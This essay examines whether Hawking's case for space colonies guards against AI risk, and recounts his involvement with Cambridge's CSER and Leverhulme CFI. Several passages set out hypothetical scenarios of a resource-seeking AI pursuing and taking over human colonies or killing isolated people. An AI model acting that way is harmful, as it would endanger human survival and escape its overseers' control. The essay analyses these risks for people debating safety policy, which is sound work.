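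Hawking went on to say in the lecture that if the redesigned human race reduces or removes the risk of destroying itself, it will probably spread to other planets and stars. Later, from 2001, he argued nearly the reverse, that people should settle space in order to survive.

Hawking then suggested that machines might travel to other stars in place of people. Nothing can travel faster than light, so a round trip to the nearest star would take at least eight years, and one to the centre of the galaxy about a hundred thousand. Genetic engineering might produce people who live that long, but he thought sending machines would be easier and was almost possible already. A machine could land on a suitable planet, mine material, build copies of itself and send them on to further stars. These machines would be a new form of life, able to redesign themselves, and they "could eventually replace DNA based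 life", much as DNA may have replaced something earlier.

Self-replicating probes would also need an AI to work, as *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) points out. Hawking didn't suggest that the probes would be hostile, but in his 2015 Reddit answers he accepted that an AI with almost any goal will try to acquire more resources. An AI that does this, and that crosses space more easily than people do, could reach any colony they founded and would have a reason to take it over. Both premises of this objection are Hawking's, but he seems never to have combined them.

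### Could some colonies hide?

Matthew Rendall's *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024) contains the best reply to Ord. Rendall argued that an AI transmitted to another world needs someone there to receive it. Some settlers would leave to get away from Earth, for religious or moral reasons or to keep humanity alive, and they would refuse contact. They might use their own superintelligence to block transmissions. Even if most settlements failed at this, humanity would still have a long future, provided there were enough of them for a few to succeed.

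A commenter answered that an AI bent on killing people would not need a receiver, because an automated probe is far easier to send than a colony. Rendall doubted that an AI would bother to hunt down hermits, and thought that defenders who saw a probe coming from far away would have the advantage. The commenter replied that the same question about motive arises on Earth, where an AI would need a reason to kill the isolated people of North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean. If it would kill them because it wants every available resource, the same motive would apply to a colony on Pluto. If it has no such motive, some people might survive on Earth too, and the colony would add little.

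Rendall's reply works better for distant stars than for Mars. He imagined that some settlers might give up modern technology, which would protect them from infected software, but nobody could survive that way on a planet without breathable air. The other method, a guardian superintelligence, would expose the colony to the same kind of danger it had left Earth to escape. Rendall's reply still shows that "almost completely correlated" is too strong a claim about a large number of scattered worlds, though it may well be right about the first few.

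### Which would come first?

All of this assumes that the colonies exist by the time the AI does. Garrett, an astronomer at Manchester, agreed with Hawking that living on several worlds would provide some protection. If AI destroyed one, people on the others could learn from the mistake, and an isolated outpost could be used to test dangerous systems. But he thought superintelligence might arrive within a few decades, while a self-sustaining settlement would take many decades or even centuries. AI can improve largely through computation, but spaceflight has to contend with energy, materials and radiation.

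Garrett used this to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. If each one builds a superintelligence before it settles a second planet, and is destroyed by it, it might broadcast for only 100 to 200 years. Even with optimistic assumptions about how often life arises, the galaxy would then contain just one or two broadcasting civilisations at a time. The silence isn't much evidence for this, because the galaxy would be equally silent if life were very rare, which was one of the explanations Hawking offered in 1996. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) also objects that a civilisation with AI and autonomous industry would be expected to send out at least a few quiet probes. Garrett called machine civilisations especially well adapted to space travel, which fits poorly with his hope that distance would keep people safe from them.

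His point about timing doesn't depend on aliens, and Hawking's own estimates support it. Hawking told the Reith audience that self-sustaining colonies were at least a hundred years away. Nine months later, he said at Imperial College London that AI was likely to surpass humans within the next hundred years, according to Felix's *Professor Hawking visits Imperial* (2016). By those estimates, AI would probably surpass humans before any colony could survive without Earth, and AI has since advanced much faster than spaceflight. Musk drew the opposite conclusion and told Isaacson in 2023 that AI had made getting to Mars "far more pressing". His conclusion makes sense only if a colony can become independent within a few decades, and, as Garrett noted, its builders will probably need advanced AI to achieve that.

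### How much of the danger comes from AI?

By Ord's 2020 estimates, AI makes up too much of the total risk to leave out of Hawking's argument for colonies. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI at one in ten, about 60% of the total. He gave engineered pandemics one in thirty and nuclear war only one in a thousand. With these figures in the formula above, and every danger except AI counted as local, a second self-sustaining world would cut the total from 16.7% to about 10.5%. All further worlds together would cut it by only another half a percentage point.

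Other forecasters have given lower figures. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament in which the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median "superforecaster", a person with a record of accurate short-term predictions, put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, so AI made up roughly half of the specialists' total and two fifths of the superforecasters'. The superforecasters have since proved less accurate about AI progress, having given an average probability of under 10% to advances that then happened, compared with about 25% from the specialists.

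The best recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey conducted in May and June 2026. The median expert attributed about 67% of this century's catastrophic risk to AI if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, and about 30% if it progresses slowly. In the rapid case, the experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10%, and of a catastrophe from any cause at 15%. The survey defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. Such an event would usually not cause extinction, and a colony on Mars would not prevent those deaths. The AI share also includes disasters that would not reach another planet, because some of the experts who gave high figures expected AI to play a part in almost every kind of catastrophe.

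After Anthropic's head of alignment science put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, Shendruk (2026) argued in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that such percentages sound scientific but have no data behind them. That is fair, since nobody can count past extinctions. But the case against relying on colonies depends only on the judgement that AI is a large part of the danger, not on a precise number. Groups that disagree widely about the total danger have put AI's share between three tenths and two thirds.

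### What Hawking wanted done about AI

Hawking's remedies for AI were all meant for Earth. In 2001 he wanted brain–computer links and genetic engineering so that people could keep up with machines. In January 2015 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, calling for research on making AI reliable and beneficial. That July he signed another calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. At Imperial he hoped that the goals of future AIs would be "aligned with ours". In 2017 he told *The Times* that people must identify such threats faster and act before they get out of control. He said this might require some form of world government, but worried that it could become a tyranny.

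Hawking left the hard part, how to give a machine the right goals and keep control of it, to researchers. But he was right to focus on making AI safer, because that reduces the common-cause risk itself and so protects people on every planet where they might live.

He seems never to have said that colonies would guard against AI, even in the *Financial Times* interview of 2014, where he discussed both.

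His last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, also treats the two subjects separately, with one chapter on whether to colonise space and another on whether AI will outsmart us. The space chapter presents going boldly into space as the way for humanity to last another million years. Durrani (2018), in *Stephen Hawking's final book*, summed up the advice on AI as embracing the prospect but planning carefully for side effects. The book is uncertain evidence of what Hawking thought at the end of his life, because he was still working on it when he died in March 2018, and colleagues, his family and his estate completed it from his archive of speeches, interviews and essays. Durrani could not tell which sentences were new, but some were certainly old. The comparison with snails that SuperSummary's *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* quotes from the AI chapter comes from the Reddit answers.

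The passage that got the most attention was older still. In a newspaper extract, Hawking predicted that rich people would breed genetically enhanced "superhumans". Reisinger (2018), in *‘Self-Designed Evolution.’ Stephen Hawking Feared the Rise of Genetically Modified Superhumans*, treated this as a fear revealed in his final essays, but the passage is the 1996 lecture with a few words changed. Laws against engineering humans "will be passed" in the lecture and "will probably be passed" in the version that ScienceAlert printed. In both, some people cannot resist improving their memory, health and length of life, and those who stay as they are can't compete and presumably "die out, or become unimportant". The one change that affects the meaning is an omission. In the extract as quoted in The Week's *Stephen Hawking predicted race of superhumans*, a redesigned human race will probably spread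 to other worlds, without the lecture's condition that it must first reduce the risk of destroying itself.

The passage also casts doubt on genetic engineering, one of Hawking's remedies for AI. If it let some people keep pace with machines, then by his account ordinary people would lose out to the superhumans instead.

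## What did Hawking do for CSER and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence?

Hawking backed two centres at his university that study AI and its dangers, though he left the research on controlling AI to others. He advised the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and used his fame to promote it. He spoke at the launch of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (Leverhulme CFI) but seems to have done little else for it.

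### How CSER began

In 2011 the philosopher Huw Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped found Skype. Tallinn told him he spent much of his time trying to get people to take the danger from AI seriously. Price was startled to hear this from someone so successful in the computer industry, according to *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (Hebden 2015), a profile of CSER. Price later talked to Martin Rees at Cambridge, Tallinn came to give a lecture, and the three agreed to found CSER to study threats to human survival. Its website opened in June 2012.

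Tallinn was worried about AI, but under Rees's influence the centre soon also took on synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering (deliberate interference with the climate), which brought it close to Hawking's list. In 2013, The Independent's *Stephen Hawking's on the team* printed six doomsday scenarios beside its report on the centre: cyber attacks, bioterrorism, food shortages, pandemics, malign computers and runaway warming. The entry on bioterrorism makes the same comparison with nuclear weapons that Hawking had made in 2001. The list leaves out nuclear war, the first threat he ever named. Rees told the British Science Festival that year that nuclear war had been the main global risk of the previous century, then turned to newer risks.

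CSER did little research of its own in its first three years. In 2013 it was, according to The Independent, "a loose coalition of scholars" funded by start-up money from Tallinn. In April 2015 it still had no premises, and its first postdoctoral researchers started that September, according to CSER's *About us*.

### What Hawking contributed

Hawking joined the board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in January 2013. Vice reported the news on his 71st birthday, when the centre was still called the Cambridge Project for Existential Risk. In its *Note on Stephen Hawking* (2018), published the day he died, the centre thanked him for helping to set it up and get it going between 2011 and 2015, and for staying on its scientific advisory board afterwards. Since 2011 was before he joined the board and before the centre had a website, he probably encouraged the founders informally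 while they were still planning, but the note gives no details.

There is little evidence that Hawking gave the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) anything beyond advice and the use of his name. He was not a founder, and he did not pay for the centre. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who joined CSER in November 2012 to help it grow, raised the money for the first researchers from grants and individual donors. When Stuart Russell joined the board, CSER announced that he would guide its team in their work on advanced AI. Nobody seems to have described a comparable task for Hawking or credited him with any of the centre's research.

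Hawking's name was useful in itself, though. Price told Hebden that CSER had deliberately filled its board with extremely well-respected people "to counter any perception of flakiness". People who talk about killer machines and the end of the world sound like cranks, and a university is less likely to house them, or a donor to fund them, if nobody eminent supports them. Price thought the plan was working. He said AI risk had become a much more mainstream topic in two years, partly thanks to CSER.

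That is hard to check, because in the same two years Elon Musk and the founders of DeepMind also spoke publicly about the danger, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published a widely read book on superintelligence. The plan certainly had limits, since Hawking was on CSER's board for more than two years before the centre could put three postdocs to work. Ó hÉigeartaigh complained of a misconception that if you set up a centre with famous people, "the University just gives you money".

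### The 2014 article

Hawking may have helped CSER most through an article he published in *The Independent* in May 2014 with Russell and two physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Max Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek. *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* mentions CSER once. Its title refers to a film then in cinemas, in which Johnny Depp plays a man who becomes a superintelligent machine. The four scientists warned that dismissing such machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history".

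They began with recent successes, such as self-driving cars and the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and expected much greater ones in the coming decades. In the near term they worried about weapons that choose their own targets, and in the medium term about economic upheaval. For the longer term, they argued that machines can in principle surpass people, because no physical law prevents particles from being organised in ways that compute better than a human brain does. Such machines could keep improving their own design, as the mathematician Irving Good had pointed out in 1965. The machines might outwit financial markets and human leaders, and develop weapons that people cannot understand. They wrote that the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all".

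The best-known passage compares AI to a message from a superior alien civilisation announcing that it will arrive in a few decades. Humanity would hardly reply that it would leave the lights on, yet according to the passage this was more or less how it was treating AI. The comparison assumes that the visitors are coming, and coming soon, which the sceptics disputed. The argument from physics cannot settle that dispute, because it shows that superhuman machines are possible but not when they will arrive. Still, the comparison makes a fair point about preparation. In one way it is too generous to humanity, since people are building AI themselves and have far more control over it than they would over aliens.

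The article ends with a complaint that there was little serious research outside a few non-profit institutes, and names four: CSER, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, and the Future of Life Institute. Three of the four authors sat on CSER's advisory board, as the University of Cambridge (2014) noted that month, and Tegmark had just helped to found the Future of Life Institute. The biographical notes under the article list the authors' university posts and prizes but not these connections, so most readers would not have known that the authors were recommending organisations they belonged to.

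The complaint was sound. If anything, CSER deserved less credit than it was given, since it would not have its own postdoctoral researcher for another sixteen months. Mainstream AI research had not ignored the subject entirely. The field's main professional association had convened a panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008 and 2009, though this was not a research programme.

### Signatures, fame and evidence

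Hawking had similar ties to the Future of Life Institute. Its obituary, *Stephen Hawking in Memoriam*, calls him a founding member of its scientific advisory board, where he sat with Musk and the actor Morgan Freeman, according to The Register (2015). The two open letters on AI that he signed in 2015 both came from the institute. It lists him among the signatories of January's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which followed a conference it had organised with CSER, and a copy from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) confirms his signature on July's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015). The July letter argues that autonomous weapons need no rare or costly materials, so they will become cheap and spread to terrorists and dictators, which is much like his earlier reasoning about viruses. The institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar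 AI Principles* (2018) names him as a supporter of its 23 principles for beneficial AI, which researchers drew up in California in January 2017. In March 2017 the institute also named him in the headline of Conn's *Hawking, Higgs and Over 3,000 Other Scientists Support UN Nuclear Ban Negotiations* (2017), which reported scientists' support for United Nations talks on banning nuclear weapons.

This raises the worry that Hawking's fame was substituting for evidence. Fame can get an argument read, though not always, and it doesn't make the argument stronger. When Hawking joined CSER, Vice joked that he might be our best bet against the robot apocalypse unless the Terminator turned up. Grist's *My friends and I will save the world from threats* had made fun of the whole enterprise before he joined, so reporters did not need Hawking to notice CSER.

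Lists of signatures have the same weakness. Of the 20,171 people on the campaign's copy of the weapons letter, 2,981 were researchers in AI or robotics, about one in seven. The January letter has a much stronger list, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, all three founders of DeepMind, and Oren Etzioni, who in December 2014 had accused Hawking of confusing intelligence with autonomy. Etzioni could sign without changing his mind because the letter calls for research on making AI systems "do what we want them to do". It doesn't include the stronger claim that Hawking's fame spread, that AI could end the human race, so the experts' signatures don't show that they agreed with it.

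CSER did produce better evidence than this, from far less famous people. In March 2015 it opened a seminar series with a debate on experiments that had made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, argued that an accidental release was unlikely but could start a pandemic that killed more than a billion people. He multiplied the chance of an accident by the deaths it might cause, and calculated that each year of this work in one laboratory was equivalent to at least 2,000 deaths. Derek Smith of Cambridge, a co-author of the original study, replied that without such research nobody would know which mutations to watch for, or whether to spend millions preparing for a natural pandemic. According to Hebden, who described the debate, Lipsitch thought the work too dangerous even if his estimate was off by a factor of a thousand.

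Other scientists can check and dispute Lipsitch's figures, whereas Hawking's forecast of a "doomsday virus" contained nothing they could check. CSER was right to use his reputation to gain an audience at a time when people laughed at the subject, as long as it then did the kind of work Lipsitch and Smith were arguing over. It had the staff to do that work from 2015.

### The launch of the Leverhulme CFI

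CSER's next large project was a second centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which was devoted to AI alone. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, gave £10 million for it, and Cambridge ran it with the University of Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley, according to the University of Cambridge (2016). Price became its academic director. The centre was to study AI's risks and benefits together, over the short and long term. It started with seven projects, including one on trust and transparency and another on regulating autonomous weapons.

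Hawking opened the Leverhulme Centre on 19 October 2016 with a short speech (Hawking, 2016, *LCFI Launch*). He said that people spend a great deal of time studying history, which is "mostly the history of stupidity", so it was a welcome change to study the future of intelligence. He believed there is no deep difference between what a brain can achieve and what a computer can, and concluded that computers can in theory emulate human intelligence "and exceed it". It follows from his premise that computers can match human intelligence, but the claim that they can exceed it also assumes that the human brain isn't the best possible thinking machine. The 2014 article had supplied that assumption with its point about particles.

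He went on to say that AI might help undo some of the damage industrialisation has done to the natural world, and that people would surely aim to use it to end disease and poverty. The dangers he then listed were powerful autonomous weapons, "new ways for the few to oppress the many", great disruption to the economy, and perhaps, in the future, an AI with a will of its own that conflicts with ours. He described this last danger less precisely than in his 2015 Reddit answers, where he said a badly chosen goal was enough to make a machine dangerous.

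Maggie Boden, a pioneer of AI research at the University of Sussex who sat on the new centre's advisory board, also spoke that evening. She said that AI has limitations that "present grave dangers given uncritical use", according to the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*. She feared that people would trust machines that were not capable enough, which was nearly the opposite of Hawking's fear that machines would be too capable.

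Much of the speech repeated earlier writing. Hawking took several sentences from the 2014 article with small changes, including the one that calls success in creating AI the biggest event in history and possibly the last. Go replaced *Jeopardy!* as the landmark, and ending war was no longer listed among the benefits. The January 2015 letter, for which Tegmark was the contact, shares some of the wording. It is therefore hard to tell which of these lines Hawking wrote and which he took from his co-authors, although newspapers quoted them all as his.

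Near the end he traced the centre's purpose back to the article. He said that he and a few others had called for more research in 2014 because it was uncertain whether AI would be the best or the worst thing for humanity, and that he was "very glad that someone was listening to me!" He was half joking, and the claim is only partly convincing, because Price, Rees and Tallinn had been trying to start such research since 2011 and did not need the article to give them the idea. The article may have made a trust more willing to pay for the research, but only Hawking said so at the launch.

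### The two centres in 2025 and 2026

Since November 2023, both centres have belonged to Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, along with a third centre, for "human-inspired" AI. S.M. Amadae, a political scientist who works on nuclear war, climate change and AI, became CSER's director in March 2025, according to the institute's page *Sonja Amadae*. At the Leverhulme CFI, Stephen Cave is academic director and Rachel Adams is executive director, according to the institute's *Academic staff* page.

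CSER covers nearly all the threats Hawking usually named. Its research deals with biological and environmental risks, AI, and extreme technological risk in general, and its master's course adds nuclear security and natural catastrophes, according to CSER's *Course Content*. Nuclear war, which the 2013 list of scenarios left out, has become prominent again. In May 2026 the centre launched a free textbook and course on nuclear weapons, which Amadae developed with colleagues in Cambridge and Helsinki. In the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines*, Amadae warned that leaders who have perhaps 15 minutes to decide on a nuclear strike might fall back on AI systems, some of which tend towards rapid escalation. This danger involves both nuclear war and AI, which Hawking usually discussed separately.

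The Leverhulme CFI has a narrower remit than CSER and studies the nature, ethics and impact of AI. Its founding projects on autonomous weapons and on AI and democracy relate directly to two of the dangers in Hawking's speech, weapons and oppression. Neither centre lists space settlement among its main subjects, which is unsurprising for CSER, since Rees rejected Hawking's hope of finding safety in space.

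CSER pays for its work with a mix of grants and gifts. The Grantham Foundation, an environmental charity, has funded a post on environmental risk. UK Research and Innovation, the government's research funder, is paying for a programme to help civil servants use research, and CSER advertised a fixed-term job on it in April 2026 (*Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)*, 2026). The university also asks the public for donations to the centre. The Leverhulme CFI had an easier start, with one large ten-year grant. If those years ran from the launch, the grant ended in October 2026.

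The 2014 article also named Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which the university closed in 2024, but the field as a whole has grown. According to Physics Today (2026), XLab at the University of Chicago teaches undergraduates a class called "Are we doomed?" and plans to offer a degree. AI companies now employ many of the people who work on whether AI can be controlled, a question the 2014 article described as left to small non-profits.
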